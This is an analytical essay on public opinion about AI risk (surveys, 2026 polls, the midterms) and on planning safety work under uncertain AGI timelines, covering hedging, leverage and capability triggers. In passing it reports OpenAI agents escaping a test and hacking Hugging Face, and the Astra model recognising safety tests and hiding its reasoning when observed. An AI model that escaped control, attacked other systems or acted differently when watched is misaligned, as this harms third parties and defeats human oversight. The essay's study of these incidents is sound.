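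Menon and Zhang's survey also dealt only with jobs. Someone may dismiss a warning about unemployment but take seriously a warning about losing control of AI, and none of the policies they listed was mainly a safeguard against that. They questioned people only once, so they could not measure the effect of years of similar news. In March 2024, no AI agent had yet broken out of a test and hacked another company, so a reader today might find a near date easier to believe.

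These are reasons to repeat the experiment rather than ignore it. Menon and Zhang note that their result fits earlier research on other risks, which found that making people feel closer to a danger does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

### Longer warnings and other subjects

A longer warning may influence people more than a forecast date does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The event lasted about an hour and included a talk, a conversation that raised counterarguments, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 audience members who completed surveys with the same questions before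 and after the event.

On average, these people raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unhindered from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended on what they already knew. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them.

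The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was about three times the average that AI researchers gave in 2023. The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, newcomers shifted the most, and they are the people a public campaign would most need to reach. The event probably changed worry more than policy views, since 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

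Most people will never spend an hour hearing about AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Extinction performed worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, and they underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. The last explanation matters most for premise 5, because people who notice AI improving but expect it to improve by the same amount each year can badly misjudge where it is heading.

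The message test shows which themes worked better but not why, so the explanations rest on psychological research about other topics. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for advocacy groups and were looking for a message that would mobilise people. However, their internet search data are consistent with the test result. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

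### What people expect

A warning that AI will soon surpass humans may sound absurd to people who think it never will. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. About 72% thought AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, and 66% thought superintelligent machines beyond human control would never exist. Only about 10% expected such machines within ten years, while 83% expected major medical breakthroughs from AI at some point and more than half expected them within ten years.

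The wording probably made people more sceptical. Even AI researchers give much later dates when a question mentions occupations rather than tasks. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job, which is odd unless they thought some jobs need a human for reasons other than intelligence. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

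*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in a national survey of Americans, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two years away. The survey ended in 2023, so the typical respondent expected AGI by 2025, earlier than the median of 2027 that Daniel Kokotajlo held in January 2024. If believing that AGI is near were enough to make people act, a movement should have formed then.

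Many respondents may have had something much weaker than a Superhuman AI Researcher in mind. But 63% also supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, which suggests they saw a danger. Belief that advanced AI would arrive soon and support for drastic policies were widespread in the United States before the acceleration of 2026, but neither had led to a law.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026, after several months of alarming news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and a larger share worried about people misusing them. Quinnipiac University published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos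 poll, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports one by AP-NORC, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most would slow it, not stop it |
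| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | What US AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
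| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Probably a little over a third of Americans take the danger to human survival very seriously, and about as many again are uneasy about it. These polls could be cited to claim that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that only a third do, because Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who is at least somewhat concerned, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely. The 38% who are very concerned are much closer to the 33% who see a high risk.

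In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% would slow AI development or stop it. Support for a slowdown was lower in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, mainly because almost a third of people were unsure or gave no answer. Of those who took a side, 81% thought a slowdown would be good.

Support for a full stop depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. Quinnipiac's poll also offered a slowdown, and 30% chose to stop. Some people who say yes to a pause probably just want companies to be more careful.

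Pollsters can also describe a policy favourably. Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Sanders and Casar, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reports. The bill's supporters describe it as a pause until guardrails exist, and few people will say they oppose guardrails, which 91% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll thought it important to have.

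Mentioning foreign competition does not seem to reduce support for caution much. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But respondents in these polls did not have to accept that China would take the lead, and someone who generally prefers safety to speed may change their mind if a slowdown would have that result.

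### How much opinion has changed

Public concern about AI was already high in 2023, so high numbers in autumn 2026 do not show that recent progress made people more worried. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In May that year, The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported that 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity. That figure cannot be directly compared with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the earlier question asked people to choose between a threat and a help, and the later one asked about concern.

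Pollsters can measure change only by asking the same question again. Quinnipiac has repeated several of its questions, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) compares its results for April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) tracks trust in businesses that use AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of the danger, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many name AI without being prompted.

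| Repeated question | Results |
|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025, 70% in March 2026 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News, voters) | 56% in 2023, 63% in December 2025 |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |
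| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025, 27% in 2026 |
| Names AI as a likely cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025, 34% in summer 2026 |

Americans have clearly become more negative about AI since early 2025. The share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, far more than the poll's 3.3-point margin of error. But the whole rise came before the summer of 2026, and the small change since March could easily be chance.

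People did not feel better informed as their views became more negative. Over the same period, the share who thought they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI went from 47% to 45% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). They were using AI more, though, so experience may have changed their minds more than information did.

Awareness of extinction risk later rose from 24% to 34%, an increase that is probably too large to be chance, even with only about 300 people in each survey. The Existential Risk Observatory itself puts little weight on the exact level, because it recruits participants online and some do not take the questions seriously. But it used the same method for the earlier figures, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

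The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has probably changed less. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May with a differently worded question, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The pollsters asked different questions, so a change of a few points could go undetected, but there is no sign of a big jump after the summer.

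### What moved opinion

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But capabilities had also improved quickly in 2023 and 2024, when Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI was lower than it is now. That trust then rose until 2025 while AI kept improving, which suggests that speed alone does not determine how people feel about AI.

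Job fears fit the timing better. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, slightly more than the rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good. But CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that when CBS News and YouGov asked a similar question in May 2026, belief in job losses had been steady over the past year. The results also conflict on age, with Quinnipiac finding Gen Z the most pessimistic about jobs and CBS finding younger people less likely than older ones to expect losses. Jobs are clearly a common worry, but they may not explain the change.

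Data centres give people a reason to oppose AI even if they have no view about how capable it will become. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 72% did. Fast AI progress contributes to the building boom, but people who object for these reasons are not heeding warnings about superintelligence.

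The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more plausible cause of the rise in awareness. OpenAI's escaped agents carried it out before either company knew about it. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of job losses (65%) or extinction. The poll did not include the hacking question before the attack, so the attack's effect is uncertain.

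The Existential Risk Observatory's post attributes the rise in awareness to faster progress and to the summer's rogue AI incidents, which received a lot of media attention, though it presents this as a personal impression. Its two most recent surveys were at least six months apart, so anything that happened between them could have contributed.

Campaigners have found the incident useful. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most persuasive sequence of messages began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with both sexes and both political camps. Because the incident was only one part of the sequence,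 the test cannot show how much it persuaded people by itself. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September probably had a smaller effect on general attitudes. Reuters/Ipsos polled in August, after the Hugging Face incident, and again in September, after Coxon had resigned and executives had called for a slowdown. The share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose by three points, but with samples of this size, a difference of almost four points could be chance. A dramatic warning may still have made people who were already worried feel more strongly, which this question would not detect.

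The executives' warnings reached people. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a further signal that month, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But only 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac. People who distrust an executive may dismiss the executive's warning, or they may conclude that the company needs watching.

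An older survey supports the second possibility. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in data from 2023 that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions on AI. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more likely to support them. These are correlations, so they do not show that a warning that makes someone see more risk will also change their policy views.

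The effect of speed is also hard to separate from that of its rival explanations because fast progress helped cause several of them. Agents could not have hacked Hugging Face if AI had not become much better at such tasks, and Dario Amodei gave faster progress as the first reason for his call to slow down. The pace may therefore affect the public mainly through events and through the alarm of people who follow AI closely. If so, premise 5 is wrong that people will draw the conclusion from watching AI improve, and they may need to see something go wrong first.

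This would be a problem for anyone counting on the public to act early, because accidents are unpredictable and a dangerous capability may develop without one happening first. The Hugging Face failure that got people's attention was also relatively mild, and the next one could be much worse.

### From worry to votes

Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This figure doesn't show how strong their preference was. A voter may prefer such a candidate on AI and still choose the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

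Opinions about AI may have been less settled than opinions on other subjects. In the same poll, 16% of voters offered no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues, including the economy and immigration. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had similarly found that people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

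Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI had become a prominent issue, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These subjects are close to the ones that had worked best in the message tests, and most have little to do with how soon AI might escape human control.

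The Democratic victory does not show that the public voted for AI safety. Quinnipiac's September poll gave the party a 13-point lead on AI, almost the same as its 12-point lead in the race for the House, so voters may simply have preferred the party they already supported. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

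Transformer also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured AI safety did well. That could matter more than how many votes the issue of AI decided, because politicians who had feared the industry's money now have less reason to, and may support a law even if few voters will reward them for it. But in a wave election, groups can look effective because they backed candidates who would have won anyway.

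### The accord and the president

The clearest government response before the election was a voluntary accord between the White House and major AI companies, which calls for internal and external reviews but relies on the companies' cooperation. President Trump met technology leaders in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans doubted that the companies could regulate themselves and wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

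Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. But in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, and two-thirds, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate it. Public opinion had therefore moved well ahead of policy, which had stayed where the president wanted it.

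His opposition may also be dividing the parties. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI had not yet strongly polarised advanced democracies. This fits YouGov's poll at the start of June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some of the wider gap may come from differences between the pollsters. But if Republicans have started to follow Trump's lead, further progress in AI could make Democrats more worried and leave many Republicans unmoved.

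Low trust in politicians is another obstacle. In October, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, about the same as in April. In May, two-thirds expected that government policy would not ensure people used AI appropriately. People who want regulation but doubt that any government will provide it have little reason to base their vote on it.

According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the election, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The Democrats take control in January 2027, but any law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Without either, supporters would have to wait until his term ends in January 2029, more than a year after Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

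## What to do when the date is uncertain

A law that takes effect in 2029 cannot prevent a disaster in 2027, but it could prevent one in 2035. Whether the law is worth working on depends on how likely each date is, which forecasters have studied at length. It also depends on leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if a given timeline is correct. The expected value of an effort is its leverage on each timeline multiplied by that timeline's probability, summed over all the timelines.

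Suppose AI will arrive either early or late, and a team has time for only one of two projects. A quick project, such as improving security at AI companies, cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1.0 percentage point if AI comes early and by 0.2 if it comes late. A slow project, such as founding a research field, achieves nothing if AI comes early and cuts the risk by 0.8 points if it comes late. If p is the chance of an early date, the average reductions are

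quick project: 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

slow project: 0.8(1 − p)

The quick project reduces the risk more on average only if p, the chance of an early date, is above 37.5%. At 45%, a late date is still more likely, but the quick project cuts the risk by an average of 0.56 points and the slow one by 0.44. A team that planned for the most likely date would therefore choose the slow project, even though it reduces the risk less on average.

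People can also make the same mistake in favour of early dates. If the slow project cut the risk by 2 points in the late case, it would be the better choice whenever the chance of an early date was below 64%.

### Why early dates may deserve more weight

If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them can make more difference. The risk of an AI takeover is probably higher too, so there is more risk to reduce. A reader of Ord's Forethought essay added that work to prepare for an early arrival is easier to target, because the world will have changed less by then. The reader also expected this work to stay useful if AI came late, but thought work to prepare for a late arrival would be less useful if AI came early.

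Some work planned for an early date is still useful if AI arrives later. Better security at AI companies helps whenever AI arrives, but close ties with one president's advisers lose most of their value when the president leaves office.

People can also postpone work aimed at a late date, but work aimed at an early date has to happen now. Suppose the team does the quick project first and then, if AI has not arrived, starts the slow one and gets half its benefit. In the late case, the two projects together cut the risk by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 points. If a team that starts with the slow project would have no time for the quick one, then starting with the quick one is better whenever the chance of an early date is above about 17%.

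Starting late hurts a project more if its results compound. If a research field doubles in size every three years, founding it three years late halves its size at every later date. A report that takes a year to write may lose almost nothing from a late start, as long as someone still finishes it in time.

### Why later dates may deserve more weight

The most detailed reply to the case for early dates is Forethought's research note on leverage, which Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill wrote in January 2026. They call it rough and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They compare three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

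Their first counterargument is that resources and understanding grow over time. The effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would have between two and six times as much money and staff in 2035 as in 2027, and would probably know better how to use them. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so each extra researcher might matter less.

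Their other counterargument is that preventing a takeover does more good if the future it saves is a good one. Let P be the probability that people avoid an AI takeover, and let K be how good the future is if they do. On this scale, 0 is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve. If an action raises P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, it adds

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

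The part before the plus sign is the benefit of making a takeover less likely. The rest is the benefit of making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K for the three dates.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate of K | MacAskill's estimate of K |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
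| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rate the 2035 case highest. They think an early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and that a late one gives authoritarian governments such as China's more influence. By their figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

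These numbers are too uncertain to rely on much. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and Taylor and MacAskill admit that on another day they might have rated the early date highest. They also assume that almost all the possible value lies in futures close to the best one. Someone who thinks a fairly good future is worth nearly as much as the best one would see less difference between the dates. Even if the numbers are wrong, anyone comparing timelines has to consider what happens after people avoid a takeover.

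Forethought's note concludes that work against an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if timelines are 2 to 10 years. For researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately, leverage is highest at the short end of that range, where skilled people are scarce. For funders it is highest at the long end, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars until there are enough organisations and trained researchers to receive it, and because they may later be able to hire as many AI researchers as they can pay for.

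Work to improve the future beyond avoiding an AI takeover has the most leverage if timelines are longer than 10 years. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether such improvements will be easier to make later, but they expect people to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover on longer timelines, and so of benefiting from the improvements. Let K be the value of the future if people avoid a takeover. If their chance of avoiding one is 50%, raising K by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the expected value. If it is 80%, the same increase adds 0.08.

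### Ord's case for covering every date

Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates that experts find credible. In his Forethought essay, he favours hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments hedge too little, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and neglect projects that need five years or more.

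Another reader of the Forethought essay doubted that these people are hedging well. The reader thought too few were trying to delay dangerous AI, and that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never considered how those problems could be solved if AI came soon. People who often discuss early dates may therefore still be doing work that would be useless if those dates were right.

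Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. In March 2026 he gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so a book would keep about 80% of its value. More generally, suppose a project is worthless if AI arrives before it pays off, and the chance of that is q. To match a quick alternative that works equally well at any date, the project must be at least 1/(1 − q) times as valuable if it pays off in time. That is 1.25 times if q is 20%, twice if q is 50%, and ten times if q is 90%.

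In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that losing even half of a project's expected value hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. He co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income and which more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. But few new organisations do that well, so founders should allow for the chance of failure before assuming that their project will do ten times as much good.

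Ord also thinks people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. Someone can feel that regret and still have made the right choice, just as a person whose house never burns down was right to insure it.

People can divide the work of preparing for different dates. Ord imagines a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, and different people can do each job. Similarly, Ord would have people who can achieve something now stay where they are, and let those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government take it.

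This division of labour makes sense when each extra person adds less than the one before. Uncertainty alone does not justify it, because if results grew in proportion to effort, a community that wanted the largest average benefit would put everyone on the project with the higher expected value. The table uses the same invented projects and assumes results rise with the square root of effort.

| Chance of an early date | Quick project with all the effort | Slow project with all the effort | Best share for the slow project |
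|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 points | 0.64 points | 76% |
| 37.5% | 0.50 points | 0.50 points | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 points | 0.40 points | 31% |
| 70% | 0.76 points | 0.24 points | 9% |

If the chance of an early date is 50%, the best split of people between projects cuts the risk by 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.60 points if everyone works on the quick project.

Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test on thezvi. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback for a later date. This is a good test for a government's overall plan, but too strict for a single project. A student who starts a doctorate now will not finish it in 2027, but if nobody starts one, there will be too few experts in 2032.

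Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. If he is right, the part of a plan that covers early dates should consist mostly of ways to gain time.

### How the November 2026 evidence changes the balance

Ord estimated a one-in-five chance of an early date before METR's report on Anthropic. The report should raise that estimate, though by less if Ord is right that METR overstates the acceleration. If the chance rises from 20% to 50%, the best share for the slow project in the table falls from 76% to 31%. A five-year project then has to be twice as valuable as the quick alternative to be worth choosing, up from 1.25 times.

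Ord guessed that if someone's best option took 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after taking AI timelines into account. That fraction should now be lower. It makes sense to drop projects that were only slightly better than a quicker alternative, but one that was ten times better would still be worth doing.

Evidence about when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive affects how much safety work can achieve, as well as how likely each date is. If an SAR is a year away, a project that needs 18 months will finish too late to prepare anyone for it. As more people move to the projects that can still finish in time, each newcomer adds less.

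*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends a much bigger shift, because Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Jurkovic argues that most people who do non-technical work on AI safety should switch to projects that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. They should press AI companies directly, or lobby California's government, for a pause or a drastic slowdown. If an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurred, Jurkovic would have them lobby Congress and the president too.

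A median of early 2028 cannot justify such a large shift by itself, because about half the probability is on later dates. Jurkovic's argument about leverage is stronger. If the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, in many cases only a pause or drastic slowdown within the next year would prevent a catastrophe. Work that makes a pause or slowdown more likely could therefore be far more valuable than anything that helps only later.

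But if the campaign succeeds, dangerous AI will arrive later, and slow projects will matter again. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The people doing alignment research and running inspections during those years could use the time better if others had already trained researchers and worked out how to inspect data centres. Even someone who accepts Jurkovic's dates therefore has a reason to keep some slow work going.

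Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call it premature to give up on legislation, as some people have in response to the early dates. They accept that Congress probably won't act within a few months, but think states could. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect has promised to start working with the legislature on the report's recommendations in January. If a law would cut the risk by more than five times as much as a measure that is certain to work, the law is the better bet even with only a 20% chance of passing in time.

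### Calendar dates and capability triggers

Planners can rely less on forecasts by tying the start of a measure to what AI can do. A date-based measure, such as the European Union's duties for high-risk AI, starts on a fixed day. A capability-triggered measure, such as the if-then commitments Karnofsky recommends, starts when a model shows a specified ability. The table shows what happens to each when the forecast is wrong.

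| | AI arrives earlier than forecast | AI arrives later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Date-based measure | Starts too late | Starts before anyone needs it, and critics press for its repeal |
| Capability-triggered measure | Starts in time, if tests detect the ability and the safeguard is ready | Stays off until someone needs it, though the preparation still costs money |

A trigger looks better in both cases, but only if people prepare the safeguard in advance. If the trigger comes a year before the danger, a law that takes two years to put in place will be too late if legislators start only then. If they instead pass the law now, with powers that stay dormant until the trigger, and the remaining steps take six months, the safeguard will be ready six months before the danger. California's proposed shutdown orders would work like this. Somebody still has to decide when to start preparing,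 so a trigger makes the forecast less important but doesn't replace it.

Triggers also depend on tests, which can be inconclusive. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped the release, but one that restricts a model only after proof of danger would not have. People who write triggers therefore have to decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result.

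A company can also change its own triggers. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Voluntary triggers sometimes work. For example, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding how good Astra was at hacking. But they are weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when a company is most likely to reach a dangerous capability.

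Regulators could instead tie rules to computing power. *Beyond the Threshold* points out that a training run either used 10²⁶ operations or it didn't, whereas people can keep arguing about benchmarks. However, as training methods improve, companies can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit would let through increasingly dangerous models unless regulators kept lowering it.

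Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach capability thresholds. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make disputed judgements about which models to block. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

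A delay's length in days is a poor guide to how much time it gains. Amodei's proposed waiting period would begin whenever a company has a significantly more capable model and last 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay a SAR by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide distributions. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model gains only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

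Another approach is to make the strength of a rule adjustable. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobcan time a pause precisely, because nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that starts too early stops AI at a stage when safety work achieves relatively little, and keeps people from learning more about when the critical period will be. The essay suggests caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or a tax with a variable rate, which regulators could tighten as evidence of danger grew. The drawback is that companies would have a reason to lobby against every adjustment.

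How a measure ends needs as much thought as when it starts. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. If alignment took longer than planned, a pause with a fixed end date would expire before the safeguards were ready.

### What haste and delay cost

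Rules designed for the early arrival of transformative AI can do harm if it comes late. Ord thinks American controls on chip exports may be an example. They hold China back if transformative AI arrives soon, but by 2035 they will have given China 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry, which might be ahead by then. He writes in the Forethought essay that the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The controls could still prove worthwhile if the early years matter most, but officials have to consider their later effects too.

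Haste also wears people out. Hashim and colleagues quote Mrinank Sharma, who used to lead a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He recalls colleagues describing themselves as "underwater" and "constantly sprinting", and warned that people cannot reason clearly in that state. This is one former employee's account, but mistakes made by tired people would be especially dangerous in work that consists largely of noticing what others have missed.

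Whether overwork helps depends on how soon the date comes. Suppose someone works 50% more than usual for a year, then burns out and does nothing the next year. After one year they have done 1.5 years' work, more than a colleague who kept a normal pace. After two years the colleague is ahead, with two years' work to 1.5.

Some preparations do little harm whichever date is right. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States take "low-regret" steps now, so that it can slow AI development later if automated research proves as dangerous as many AI researchers fear. They look for policies with minimal downside if the danger turns out to be overblown. Preparing to slow AI down has far smaller drawbacks than actually slowing it, so a much smaller chance of an early date is enough to justify preparing.

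Waiting for better evidence is attractive because the right choice depends so heavily on the date. In the earlier example of the team with two projects, suppose the chance of an early date is 40%. Starting the quick project now would cut the risk by 0.52 points on average. If the team could learn the date first without losing any time, it would always choose the right project and cut the risk by 0.88 points on average.

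But the team might learn that AI was coming early only when it was too late to finish the quick project. It would then achieve nothing in the early case, and its average would fall to 0.48, slightly worse than if it had started the quick project without waiting. Ord expects governments to face this problem, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI has almost arrived. He thinks only the most knee-jerk responses will be possible by then.
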